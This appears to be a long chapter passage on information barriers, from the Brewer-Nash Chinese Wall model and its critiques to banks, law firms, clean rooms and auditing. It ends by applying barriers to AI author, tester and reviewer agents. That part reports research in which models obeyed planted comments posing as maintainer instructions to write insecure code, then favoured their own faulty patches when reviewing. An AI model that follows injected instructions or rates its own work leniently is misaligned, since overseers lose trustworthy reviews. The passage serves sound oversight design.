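Many people now prefer "information barrier" or "ethical wall" because "Chinese Wall" attaches a nationality to an unrelated practice. Harry Low, a judge on the California Court of Appeal, objected to the phrase's ethnic focus in a 1988 case and proposed "ethics wall" instead. "Information barrier" is also easier to understand for someone who has never heard the older phrase. Computer scientists mostly still use the old name for Brewer and Nash's policy.

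### Files, companies and conflict classes

Brewer and Nash organise a firm's information on three levels:

- An **object** is a file with information about one company.
- A **company dataset** contains all the objects about the same company.
- A **conflict-of-interest class** contains the datasets of all the companies that compete with each other.

Every dataset belongs to exactly one class. In the paper's example, a firm holds information on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. The bank is alone in its class, and the two oil companies share another.

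The computer records which objects each person has read. The record starts out empty, and a person's first request always succeeds. After that, the answer depends on the record. If ds(o) is the dataset that contains object o, and coi(o) is its conflict-of-interest class, the read rule is:

**A person may read object o if, for every object p that she has already read, ds(p) = ds(o) or coi(p) ≠ coi(o).**

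An analyst may read more about a company whose files she has already opened, or open the files of a company that doesn't compete with any she has already read about. The table shows four successive requests from a new analyst.

| Request | Datasets she has already read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file on Oil Company-A | None | Allowed, because it is her first request |
| Read a file on Bank-A | Oil Company-A | Allowed, because banks and oil companies are in different classes |
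| Read a file on Oil Company-B | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | Refused, because she has read the files of a rival in the same class |
| Read another file on Oil Company-A | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | Allowed, because it is in a dataset she has already read |

If she had started with Oil Company-B, the computer would have refused her access to Oil Company-A's data. Two analysts who join the firm on the same day with the same permissions can therefore have different permissions a week later, only because they chose to read different things.

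This was unusual in computer security, where the leading model was a military one called Bell-LaPadula. Each file has a classification such as "secret", each person has a clearance, and the computer compares the two. Brewer and Nash illustrate what this model lacks with the case of an analyst who falls ill. A manager wants a colleague to take over one of the analyst's companies, which is acceptable only if the colleague has not already read a rival's files. The manager can't learn this from a list of clearances, because it records what the colleague was allowed to read, not what he actually read.

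### How many analysts a firm needs

Under the read rule, nobody can read more than one dataset in a class. Brewer and Nash use this to prove that if a class contains n company datasets, a firm needs at least n people for every file in the class to have someone who can read it. The firm therefore needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. For the bank and the two oil companies, the minimum is two analysts.

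The minimum number of analysts is enough only if somebody plans who reads what. Suppose the firm's largest class consists of five car makers, and each of its five analysts has read a different car maker's files. If all five then choose to read about Oil Company-A, none of them may read about Oil Company-B. The computer's record of what they have read is permanent, so the firm has to hire a sixth analyst.

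### How information leaks between people who obey the read rule

The read rule alone does not keep rivals' information apart. In Brewer and Nash's example, User-A has access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A, while User-B has access to Oil Company-B and Bank-A. The read rule allows both. Suppose User-A learns from Oil Company-A's files that it plans to borrow heavily to buy a new oilfield. She considers this relevant to Bank-A, which would make the loan, so she adds a note to one of its files. When User-B opens that file in his ordinary work, he learns the plans of Oil Company-B's competitor.

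User-A may not have wanted to help Oil Company-B, and User-B asked only for files he was allowed to read. To prevent this kind of leak, the computer also has to control where people write.

The Chinese Wall policy can't stop all information from moving between datasets, because analysts need to compare a company with the rest of its industry. Brewer and Nash therefore set aside one dataset for sanitised information, which is disguised so that readers can't tell which company it came from. This dataset is the only one in its class, so it conflicts with no other dataset and everybody may read it.

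Disguising a company's information only works if the sanitised data covers enough companies. Suppose Oil Company-A made a profit of $100 million, and the sanitised dataset gives the average profit of the firm's two oil clients as $120 million. Anyone who has read Oil Company-A's files can work out that Oil Company-B made $140 million. Brewer and Nash acknowledged that sanitising requires enough data, but they assumed it was possible and left the method to others.

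With sanitised information as the one exception, the write rule is:

**A person may write to object o if, for every object p that she has already read, ds(p) = ds(o) or p is sanitised.**

A user can write to a file only if she has read no unsanitised files about any other company. Brewer and Nash also require that she be allowed to read the file she is writing to, but anyone who meets the first condition already is. User-A has read unsanitised files on Oil Company-A, so she can't add a note about it to Bank-A's file, where User-B could read it. More generally, their last theorem states that unsanitised information never leaves its own company's dataset, while sanitised information can flow anywhere.

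The write rule also prevents anyone who has read a company's files from adding to the sanitised dataset. Someone exempt from the rules must therefore disguise the information, and the firm has to trust that person to do it well.

### Sandhu's objection: the rules forbid too much

The write rule stops anyone who has read the files of two companies from writing anything at all, as Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*. User-A has read the files of Bank-A and Oil Company-A, and reading each company's files bars her from writing in the other's. An analyst could therefore do useful work on the system only while she had a single client. Sandhu considered this unacceptable for any system meant to be more than a read-only store of secrets.

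It would also require the firm to employ more analysts. Two analysts are enough to read all the files on the bank and the two oil companies. But an analyst who needs to both read and write in a company's files can do so for only one company, so the firm would need three. With five car makers and two oil companies, the firm would need seven analysts instead of five.

The rule forbids some harmless writing. The example has only one bank, so everybody may read its files, and copying a fact from Bank-A's file into Oil Company-A's would not tell anyone anything they weren't allowed to know. Sharifi and Tripunitara (2013), in *Least-restrictive enforcement of the Chinese wall security policy*, note that earlier researchers had found the same general problem and offer another way to enforce the policy.

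In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) relaxed the write rule and let the conflicts change as information moved. If User-A added a note to Bank-A's file, for instance, the computer could from then on treat the bank's files as conflicting with Oil Company-B's. This gives analysts more freedom to write, but one person's note could close a file to others who need it.

Sandhu attributed the excessive strictness to confusing people with the programs that act for them. In his view, the write rule is useful against a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user didn't ask for. For example, a spreadsheet program might copy a bank's figures into an oil company's file without the analyst's knowledge. A computer can prevent this by restricting the program, but it can't stop an analyst who wants to leak a secret, because she can telephone a competitor or a newspaper. The firm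 has to trust her in any case, so Sandhu saw no point in applying the rule to her.

His alternative applies different limits to people and programs. The computer keeps a permanent record of which companies each person has read about, and won't let her open their rivals' files. Each time she logs in, she chooses one of her companies to work on. If she logs in for Bank-A, every program she starts can read and write the bank's files but can't read Oil Company-A's. She can then log out and log back in for the oil company. She can also write a report that draws on both companies, if she puts it in a file labelled with both names. The computer won't open that file for anyone who has read about a rival of either company.

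Brewer and Nash applied their rules to people because, if the computer kept a separate record for each combination of person and program, an analyst could read about two rivals by using two programs. Sandhu's version avoids this by keeping a single record of what each analyst has read, whichever program she uses.

Sandhu's argument is less convincing for an analyst who is merely careless. User-A's note about the loan was an honest slip. Under Sandhu's rules, she could read about the loan, later log in for the bank and type the note from memory. Brewer and Nash's write rule would stop her from typing it into the bank's file, although she could still mention it to User-B. Still, Sandhu's version seems better for a firm whose analysts have to write reports for several clients. The firm could deal with honest slips through training and supervision. If a rule prevented analysts from recording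 their work, they would probably keep their notes somewhere else.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Bell-LaPadula, the military model, could represent the policy. Brewer and Nash claimed that it could represent either the policy's free choice or its compulsory restrictions, but not both at once. Sandhu showed that it could represent both if each person's label grew as she read about more companies. The growing label is a record of what she has read, so both sides agreed that the computer needs such a record.

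### Lin's objection: conflicts don't form tidy classes

In the same year that the policy appeared, Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, criticised its assumption that every company belongs to exactly one class. Under that assumption, if A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, then A must also conflict with C, which is often not true of real conflicts. Gupta (2009), in *Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a master's project that Lin supervised, illustrates this with the Cold War, in which the United States and the United Kingdom were each in a cold war with the Soviet Union but not with each other.

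Loock and Eloff give a commercial example in *A New Access Control Model Based on the Chinese Wall Security Policy*. A bank's clients include three airlines and two petroleum companies, and Airline A owns shares in Petroleum Company D. The bank's analysis shows that D's cash flow is getting worse. Airline A would want to know this, and D would not want it to find out, so the two are in conflict even though they are in different industries.

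Separate classes can't represent this situation correctly. If the bank keeps airlines and petroleum companies apart, one analyst may read the files of both Airline A and Petroleum Company D, despite their conflict. If it merges the two classes, an analyst who has read about Airline B can't read about D, although B has no conflict with D because it owns no shares in it. Lin solved this by letting classes overlap. The bank can do this by listing every pair of companies in conflict and refusing an analyst the files of any company paired with one she has already read about.

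When conflicts overlap, a firm can no longer work out how many analysts it needs by counting the companies in its largest class. Suppose five companies form a ring, and each conflicts only with the two next to it. The largest group of companies that all conflict with each other has two members, but the firm needs three analysts. Two analysts would have to take alternate companies around the ring, and because five is an odd number, one of them would end up with two neighbours.

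Loock and Eloff add that conflicts vary in severity and change over time. If Airline A sold its shares in Petroleum Company D, for example, the conflict between the two would end. Loock and Eloff propose giving each pair of companies a distance, which is infinite if there is no conflict. This is more realistic, but somebody has to choose the numbers and keep them up to date, and an out-of-date distance could let an analyst open a file she shouldn't see.

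Lin's objection is right about how companies behave, but Gupta goes too far in concluding that Brewer and Nash's theory "collapses". Replacing the classes with a list of pairs changes only the read rule. The write rule doesn't mention classes, so it keeps each company's information in its own dataset even if the classes overlap.

### A machine-checked version

Lin wrote in a later book chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, that the original proof had a major flaw. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) rewrote the policy so that software could check all four of its theorems. Two of the theorems cover what a person can read, one covers the minimum number of people needed, and one covers where information can flow.

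They used a tool called {log}, which automatically settles many kinds of question about sets, such as the set of files somebody has read. They also used Coq, which checks each step of a human-written proof. All four theorems held after the researchers tightened some of the definitions. This shows that the theorems follow if the classes are separate, as Brewer and Nash assumed. It doesn't resolve Lin's objection to that assumption, and the researchers named Lin's overlapping conflicts as a priority for future work.

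The exercise exposed several things that the original had left vague. One is that people can lose permission to write. Suppose an analyst who has read only Oil Company-A's files is editing one of them. If she opens a Bank-A file to check a single number, she can never edit Oil Company-A's files again. Under the original rules she gets no warning, because the computer rechecks the write rule each time she tries to write.

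A programmer could easily make the mistake of checking the write rule only once, when the analyst first asks to write, and leaving the permission in place. The analyst could then read Bank-A's file and copy its contents into Oil Company-A's. Capozucca and colleagues tried a version of the read rule that left earlier write permissions alone, and a check with {log} showed that it could break the write rule. In their corrected version, the computer keeps a list of write permissions and removes the unsafe ones whenever somebody reads a new file. They suggest that the computer could warn the analyst first, so that she can decide whether seeing the number is worth losing her permission to write.

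The original also didn't make clear whether permission to write in a file includes permission to read it. If it does, writing in Oil Company-A's file closes Oil Company-B's files to the analyst. If it doesn't, a new analyst could add her own knowledge to the files of both oil companies, as long as she had not yet read any company's files. The researchers disagreed about which meaning Brewer and Nash had intended, but found both safe, because someone who has read nothing confidential has no secrets from the files to pass on.

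The theorem about where information can flow was the hardest to check, because Brewer and Nash had never defined a flow. Capozucca and colleagues thought the original proof more or less assumed its conclusion. They adapted a definition from Kessler, in which information can flow through a chain of people. For example, one person reads a file and writes to a second file, then someone else reads the second file and writes to a third. The permissions don't all have to exist at the same time, since a secret that has reached a file stays there after the person who wrote it loses access. With this definition, they proved that unsanitised information stays within its own company's dataset, however long the chain is.

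This is strong evidence that the rules do what Brewer and Nash claimed, with one small gap. The Coq proof assumes some of {log}'s results, so the complete proof depends on the researchers having transferred them correctly. The proof also doesn't show that any firm's software follows the rules, or that the firm's employees don't share information outside the system.

### What the policy protects

The policy protects the confidential information of competing companies. It does not address whether anyone's work is correct. An analyst who adds up Oil Company-A's reserves wrongly does not violate the policy, and neither does a colleague who reads the same file and approves the total.

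An information barrier can prevent someone from correcting a mistake. Suppose the two oil companies own neighbouring parts of the same oilfield. User-A has read in Oil Company-A's files that test drilling found almost no oil, while User-B is preparing a forecast from an optimistic estimate in Oil Company-B's files. User-A could correct the forecast in one sentence, but the policy forbids her to share what she read, and Oil Company-A is entitled to that confidentiality.

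Brewer and Nash's rules need some changes to fit software checking, which has a different aim. The developer and the checker of the vaccine alarm work on the same program for the same clinic. If the clinic's files formed a single company dataset, the rules would let the checker read all the developer's notes. To keep those notes from her, the clinic would have to treat them as if they belonged to a rival company.

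## Do information barriers hold in banks, law firms and software companies?

Brewer and Nash's rules can stop an analyst from opening a rival's file, but not from hearing about it in conversation. Banks and law firms therefore also have rules on matters such as where people work, who manages them and what they earn. Some software companies use a similar barrier to reproduce a competitor's program without copying its code.

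### How banks and law firms build a barrier

Since 1988, section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act has required brokers and dealers in securities to write, maintain and enforce procedures reasonably designed to guard against the misuse of "material non-public information". This means facts that would matter to investors and that the public doesn't have. The section leaves the choice of procedures to each firm (JD Supra). Sacks and Blau (2023), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, list the minimum as written policies, procedures for crossing the information barrier, and a watch list and a restricted list of companies.

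Suppose a bank is helping Oil Company-A prepare a secret bid for Oil Company-B. A typical barrier works like this:

1. The bankers report the deal to the "control room", a group in the compliance department that manages the barrier.
2. The control room puts both companies on the watch list, which the traders can't see, and looks for suspicious trading in their shares.
3. The bankers work in an area that the traders' key cards don't open. Only the deal team can open its files, and the computer logs each access.
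4. If the bankers need a trader's advice, the compliance department can bring him across the barrier. It records what he learns and when, and he stops trading in the two companies until the bid is public.
5. The control room may later move the companies to the restricted list, which all staff can see and which limits trading and research.

The watch list is secret because a trader who saw both names appear on the same day could guess that a deal was coming. The bank should also keep the two sides' pay separate, since a trader who earned a bonus from the bid would have a reason to help it succeed.

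Law firms start from a stricter position. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under *Rule 1.10* (2023), if a conflict of interest prevents one lawyer from taking a case, it usually prevents all her colleagues too. The main exception is for a lawyer who brings the conflict from a previous firm. Suppose she used to defend Oil Company-A, and her new firm is suing it. The firm can continue without Oil Company-A's consent if it meets four conditions:

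- It screens her from the case in good time, so that she takes no part in it.
- It gives her no share of the fee.
- It promptly sends Oil Company-A a written notice that describes the barrier, and agrees to answer any questions or objections.
- She and a partner certify that they have followed the rules, both when the barrier ends and at reasonable intervals if Oil Company-A asks.

The last two conditions give a role to the company that a leak would hurt, which has the strongest reason to look for weaknesses in the barrier. Banks have no close equivalent, because an investor who loses money to an insider usually doesn't know the barrier existed.

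The exception doesn't cover lawyers who already work together. An opinion summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* says that a firm can't use a screen to protect its existing members from each other's conflicts. This seems sensible, since they may have been sharing secrets for years, while a newcomer's colleagues haven't yet heard hers.

According to the California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021), a firm's screen must both keep the newcomer away from the current case file and keep her colleagues away from anything she brought from the old case. The association's ethics committee accepts that an instruction not to look may be enough, but says a firm is more likely to satisfy a court if it also takes steps such as locking the files.

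### Managers on both sides

Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2012) examined how broker-dealers handled confidential information. They looked at 19 firms, including six of the largest, according to *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012). The examiners found a lot of informal, undocumented contact between people who had confidential information and people who could profit from it.

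They also found senior executives who were "above the wall". Such an executive might hear secrets from one unit while running another that could trade on them, with few restrictions and little monitoring. He could harm Oil Company-B's shareholders by telling his traders to buy more oil shares, without revealing anything he knew.

Day describes an extreme case at the broker-dealer Sidoti, whose chief executive had roles in research, investment banking and advising an investment fund. The firm physically separated its divisions, monitored email and restricted the fund's trading. The SEC still found that Sidoti had broken the law because its procedures were not reasonably designed to enforce the barriers.

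Law firms have the same difficulty. The California Lawyers Association warns that a screened lawyer may feel obliged to help if the lawyers on the case supervise her, and that they may feel pressure to tell her about it if she supervises them. It cites a California case in which a court disqualified an entire government law office, despite its attempt at a screen, because the head of the office had the conflict. A software company that puts its developers and testers under one manager creates a similar gap in the barrier between them, even if the two teams never meet.

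The SEC's examiners found weaknesses in the compliance offices too. Control rooms relied on bankers to tell them about deals, and the bankers were sometimes slow. Some firms didn't put a company on a list until it had officially hired them, although their bankers could have learned its plans weeks earlier. No firm could detect when an employee agreed by email or in conversation to keep something confidential and didn't tell the control room.

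The report describes gaps through which information could leak, but doesn't estimate how often it did. A firm may also claim a barrier that barely exists. FindKnowDo's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer for Failing to Protect Customers' Trading Information* describes an SEC complaint alleging that nearly all of a firm's employees, including those who traded for the firm itself, could see customers' trades. The firm had told customers that it kept its business groups separate.

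### Pay that depends on the other side

In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over their research on companies' shares. Investors expected honest opinions from the banks' analysts, but the banks also earned fees from the companies the analysts wrote about, and a negative report could lose them a deal. Regulators said that the hope of such deals had influenced the research. In private emails, Henry Blodget, a well-known analyst at Merrill Lynch, had disparaged shares that the firm was publicly recommending. The banks settled without admitting or denying the charges.

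Analysts already knew which companies their employers wanted as clients, so hiding files would not have solved this problem. The settlement therefore changed who controlled the analysts. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or decide which companies analysts covered. The banks had to keep the two groups physically apart and give them separate managers. Analysts could not attend meetings where bankers tried to win business. The banks also had to spend $432.5 million on research from independent firms for their customers.

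Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Afterwards, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative to investors.

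The new rules probably reduced the bias, although share prices had also collapsed since 2000, which may have made everyone more cautious.

The lawyers' rule on fees only partly addresses the same kind of incentive. The California Lawyers Association explains that a screened lawyer may still receive her ordinary salary, a partnership share agreed earlier, or a bonus based on the whole firm's profits. She therefore still gains if her colleagues win, which is a weak temptation in a firm of 1,000 lawyers but could be a strong one in a firm of five.

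### Do trading records show leaks?

Most leaks leave no direct evidence, so economists look for them in trading records. They identify investors connected to confidential information and test whether those investors traded unusually well before the news came out.

Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, studied investment firms that both lent to companies and traded shares. A borrower that renegotiates a loan gives its lenders private information. Firms that took part in a renegotiation and then traded the borrower's shares earned about 5.4% a year more on those trades than other institutions did on theirs. *Investment Banks as Insiders and the Market for Corporate Control* (Bodnaruk, Massa and Simonov, 2009) similarly found that financial groups advising a takeover bidder tended to own shares in the target before the bid became public.

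*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion. It looked at trades through brokerage houses and at institutions' shareholdings, and tested many kinds of connection, including takeover advice, share issues and loans. It found little sign that the banks or their clients traded on inside information before takeovers and earnings announcements. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu concluded that institutions are reluctant to use such information in traceable ways.

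That could mean that barriers and the fear of punishment work, or that people who misuse information hide their trades. Trade-by-trade records held by regulators make hiding harder. *Know Your Customer*, by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, used such records to study German banks that traded in the shares of companies they lent to. In the two weeks before good news, the lending banks built up positions that would gain from it, and they did the reverse before bad news. They did this even before unscheduled announcements, and sold or closed the positions soon after the news.

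Haselmann and his colleagues found that understanding a company or its industry did not explain why banks traded well in their borrowers' shares. Their study seems the strongest evidence that some information crosses barriers inside banks. It can't show how the information travelled, and because it averages over many banks, some of their barriers may be effective and others very poor.

### Barriers built after the information has spread

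The leading English case on information barriers set up late concerns KPMG, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Between 1996 and 1998, 168 of its people worked for Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, and learned the details of what he owned and how he held it. In July 1998, the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired, hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds, an investigation that might lead to the prince. KPMG did not tell him about the new job or ask for his consent.

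The House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998) describes the barrier that KPMG set up. About 50 people worked on the new project, after confirming that they had no confidential information about the prince. Eleven of them had previously done some work for him. The project's London staff used a restricted room in a separate building, with separate computer servers. KPMG deleted its electronic records of the prince's case, and its lawyers held the paper ones. The lawyers also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom said they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. Another 23 had left the firm and could not be found.

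This was a serious effort, but the Lords stopped KPMG from continuing. Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, held that a firm must actually keep a former client's information confidential, not just take all reasonable steps to do so. Since information normally moves around within a firm, KPMG had to show that there was no real risk of a leak. The High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999) quotes his reasons for finding that KPMG had not shown this. Both teams were large, and people moved between them and other projects, which made accidental disclosure very hard to prevent. In his view, an effective barrier should be an established part of a firm's organisation and should not rest on sworn statements from the staff involved. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) adds that KPMG had built its barrier inside a single department, while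 financial firms had standing barriers between departments.

The Lords did not require proof of a leak. Lord Hope, another of the judges, pointed out that it may be very difficult to establish afterwards how information got out or who passed it to whom.

A few months later, the High Court considered a barrier that came just as late but involved far fewer people. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes was helping a group of investors sue their auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster, when the two firms announced plans to merge. Only four people at Robson Rhodes, and perhaps a couple of secretaries, knew the investors' confidential information. One of the four had already left.

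Mr Justice Laddie ruled that a late barrier is acceptable if it works. He allowed the merger on condition that, until the lawsuits ended, the remaining three did not share premises or have professional contact with anyone involved on the other side. He saw no need to ban social contact.

Later decisions have also depended on the facts. In 2006, the Court of Appeal accepted a barrier at the law firm LeBoeuf. One judge called the burden of proof heavy but not impossible, according to NIPC Law's *Confidential Information* (2006). In 2014, a judge applied the same test to the law firm White & Case and stopped it from acting. Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014) describes his remarks about barriers as unflattering.

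Whether a barrier can still work depends on how far the information has spread. The California Lawyers Association considers a screen too late if the screened lawyer has already given important information to people working on the matter. Even if the firm takes a file back, it can't make colleagues forget what was in it. A software customer would have the same problem if it learned that its checker had attended the developer's design meetings, and would do better to find another checker.

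### Clean-room reimplementation

Software companies use a barrier called a clean room to show that they have not copied a competitor's code. Copyright protects the way a program is written, but it doesn't stop others from writing their own program that does the same job. A programmer who has read the original could reproduce parts of it without meaning to, so the company divides the work:

1. The company chooses a second team whose members have never seen the original code, and asks them to confirm this in writing.
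2. The first team reads the original and writes a specification of what it does, without including any of its code.
3. A reviewer, often a lawyer, checks that nothing protected has slipped into the specification, and passes it to the second team.
4. The second team writes the new program from the specification alone. It sends any questions in writing through the reviewer.
5. Testers compare the behaviour of the two programs, and report differences without showing the second team the original code.

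The company keeps the signed statements, each version of the specification, the questions and answers, and the second team's drafts. If the competitor sues, these records help show that the second team wrote the program independently.

Phoenix Technologies used this method to reproduce IBM's BIOS, the built-in software that starts a personal computer and lets programs use its hardware. IBM had printed the code in its technical manuals, so many engineers had read it. Phoenix had some of these engineers write a specification and gave it to programmers who had not seen IBM's code. Phoenix began selling its BIOS in 1984, and other manufacturers used it to build computers that ran software written for IBM's.

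A clean room can keep the original code out of a new program, but not mistakes in the specification, such as the averaging in the first vaccine alarm. Companies that make compatible products sometimes copy a fault deliberately because other software depends on it.

A lawsuit between two chip makers, Intel and NEC, shows that programmers working separately can produce similar code. Intel claimed that NEC had copied its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. For the trial, NEC had an engineer write new microcode in a clean room, without access to Intel's. His version also resembled Intel's in places. In 1989, the judge considered this compelling evidence that the similarities between NEC's original microcode and Intel's came from the technical constraints of the task, and found that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright.

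The similarity helped NEC, but it would worry someone who relied on separate programmers to catch each other's mistakes. The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment would worry them too.

### Separating auditors from consultants

Some conflicts of interest are too strong for an information barrier because the whole firm shares the incentive. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Even if Andersen had put its auditors and consultants on different floors, with different managers and locked files, its partners would still have known that a harsh audit might cost the firm more than half of its income from Enron.

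After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to separate auditing from some other services. The act bans firms from selling certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems, to public companies they audit. Firms may still sell these clients some other services, such as tax advice, if a committee of the client's board approves them in advance.

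The ban also addresses auditors checking their own work. An auditor who had designed a client's accounting system would later have to judge the figures it produced, and might repeat a mistake she had made in the design. An information barrier could not prevent this, because she would bring the same assumptions to both jobs. The firm could send a different person, but that person would still have a reason to avoid embarrassing the colleague who designed the system.

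Two studies published in the year of the ban differed on whether consulting fees distorted audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and whether auditors warned that a struggling company might fail. Neither study assigned fees at random, so companies that bought a lot of consulting may have differed in other ways.

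The case for the ban therefore rests less on measured harm than on how hard it is for outsiders to detect a biased audit. Under the ban, a client must pay a second firm to learn its business. The ban also leaves a conflict of interest in place, because the company still pays its auditor. The 2002 act gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of the managers who prepare the accounts. This is weaker protection than in the Gujarat trial, where auditors were randomly assigned and paid centrally.

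## How can an information barrier separate an AI author from an AI checker?

KPMG could restrict access to the prince's files, but it could not make 168 people forget what was in them. The people who run an AI model can restart it with an empty context, so a barrier that would come too late in an accounting firm can still work for software agents. The restarted model still has what it learned in training, which no barrier can remove.

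### Three agents and one code change

Suppose the clinic asks for a change to the vaccine alarm and adds one line to the specification: "The alarm must also protect the vaccines during a power cut." Three agents work on the change.

1. The author reads the specification and writes the code.
2. The test writer reads the same specification and writes tests, including the expected results, without seeing the code. The author never sees these hidden tests.
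3. An ordinary program runs the hidden tests on the code.
4. The reviewer reads the specification and the code and records the faults it finds. Only then does it receive the tests, their results and the author's explanation, and it may add to its list.

| Material | Author | Test writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author's conversation | Yes | No | No |
| Code | Yes | No | Yes |
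| Author's explanation of the change | Yes | No | After its first findings |
| Hidden tests | No | Yes | After its first findings |

In Brewer and Nash's terms, the author's reasoning and the hidden tests are rival datasets in one conflict class, so an agent that has read either may not read the other. The specification is like sanitised information, which everybody may read. Their minimum number of analysts becomes a minimum number of contexts, so two rival datasets need two contexts, even if the same model works in both. The clinic should also assign the roles in advance, because two agents could both choose the author's side if each chose freely, as Brewer and Nash allow newcomers to do.

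The analogy doesn't hold for the code itself. The author has read its own conversation, so the write rule would forbid it to write to any file outside that dataset, and the reviewer would never receive the program. A bank doesn't have this problem because nobody needs to show Oil Company-A's plans to the analyst for Oil Company-B. A reviewer has to see the code, so the barrier covers only the author's reasoning.

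The barrier can also be temporary. A bank's client wants its secrets kept for good, but the clinic only wants the checker to form its own view first. Once the checker has recorded its findings, it can safely read the explanation and may notice a claim that the code doesn't support.

Some teams already work in roughly this way. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes how agents built a set of programming tasks. For each task, one agent wrote the tests and another wrote the reference solution. Both received the same approved description, and neither could inspect the other's work or the results of running it. A human reviewer could see both agents' work.

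Dividing the work between agents doesn't create a barrier by itself. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes two tools that divide the work this way. In TestChain, one agent designs the inputs and another calculates the expected outputs. In Nexus, different agents write and review the expected results. Such a division reduces shared mistakes only to the extent that the second agent works without seeing the first one's reasoning.

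### Why each role needs its own context

The author's decisions stay in a model's context even if the model is told to disregard them. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which concerns private data, each record has a label, and once an agent reads a protected record, its whole context takes on that label. By the same reasoning, an agent that has played the author can't become an untainted test writer later in the conversation. It needs a new context, just as the analyst in Brewer and Nash's example needs a colleague.

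Access controls also work better than asking an agent not to look. A coding agent can open any file its tools can reach, and it may open the hidden tests while looking for examples of how to write one, without intending to cheat. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* enforces its boundaries by controlling what each agent's copy of the files contains, which tools it may use and where its programs run. The hidden tests still have to run on the author's code, so an ordinary program needs access to both. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a similar split for scientific software, in which the compiler can read files that the coding agent can't.

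### Reviewing code in the conversation that produced it

In practice, the agent that wrote a change often reviews it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the effect of this on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their main coding test, a model wrote patches for problems taken from real open-source projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers obtained ratings of identical code in three settings:

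- in a new context, where the code appeared as something the user had supplied
- in the author's conversation, as a follow-up question
- in the same response that produced the code

They measured discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the working patch higher scores 1.

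The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new context, 0.92 in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 within the same response. The model therefore ranked a faulty patch above a working one in about one, eight and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively. The AUROC fell mainly because the model rated faulty patches higher, while its ratings of working patches changed less. These figures come from the patch-correctness test and are not averages over the ten models. Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task.

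The effect on decisions could be larger. In another test, the researchers planted code comments disguised as instructions from the project's maintainers to do something insecure. They took the cases where the model had obeyed and asked it whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve when the request followed on from its own work.

Stating who wrote the code made little difference. When the code was in a new context, attributing it to the same model, to another model or to nobody changed a model's average rating by no more than about half a point out of ten. To remove the bias, a team therefore has to move the code to a new context, because adding "another developer wrote this" to the end of the author's conversation isn't enough.

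The bias is also easy to miss. When the researchers replaced the reviewing model's own work with another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A company that tested its reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code would conclude that follow-up questions were harmless, and then use them on the reviewer's own code, where they cause bias. Giving models more room to reason before answering did not consistently improve the results.

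Khullar and colleagues studied only short exchanges, so the size of the effect is unknown in the multi-step sessions where agents now do much of their work. Song found only a small, statistically insignificant gain from a fresh session. Still, a new context is an easy precaution that mainly requires some extra computation, because the model has to process the code again.

### Does a model know its own code?

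Oddly, the position of the code matters much more than a statement about its author. Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise their own answers. If so, a reviewer could still recognise and favour its own code in a new context.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models short Python programs, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written the program. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own programs a model recognized and the share of other programs it correctly said it had not written. Guessing gives 50%, and the models scored between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 answered no every time, and two of the other models answered yes for most programs.

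The models did better at choosing their own program from a pair, but this was because they tended to pick the longer one. GPT-5 picked its own program over Grok's 82% of the time, while a rule that always picked the longer program would have been right 98% of the time. Models that wrote shorter programs therefore did worse than chance.

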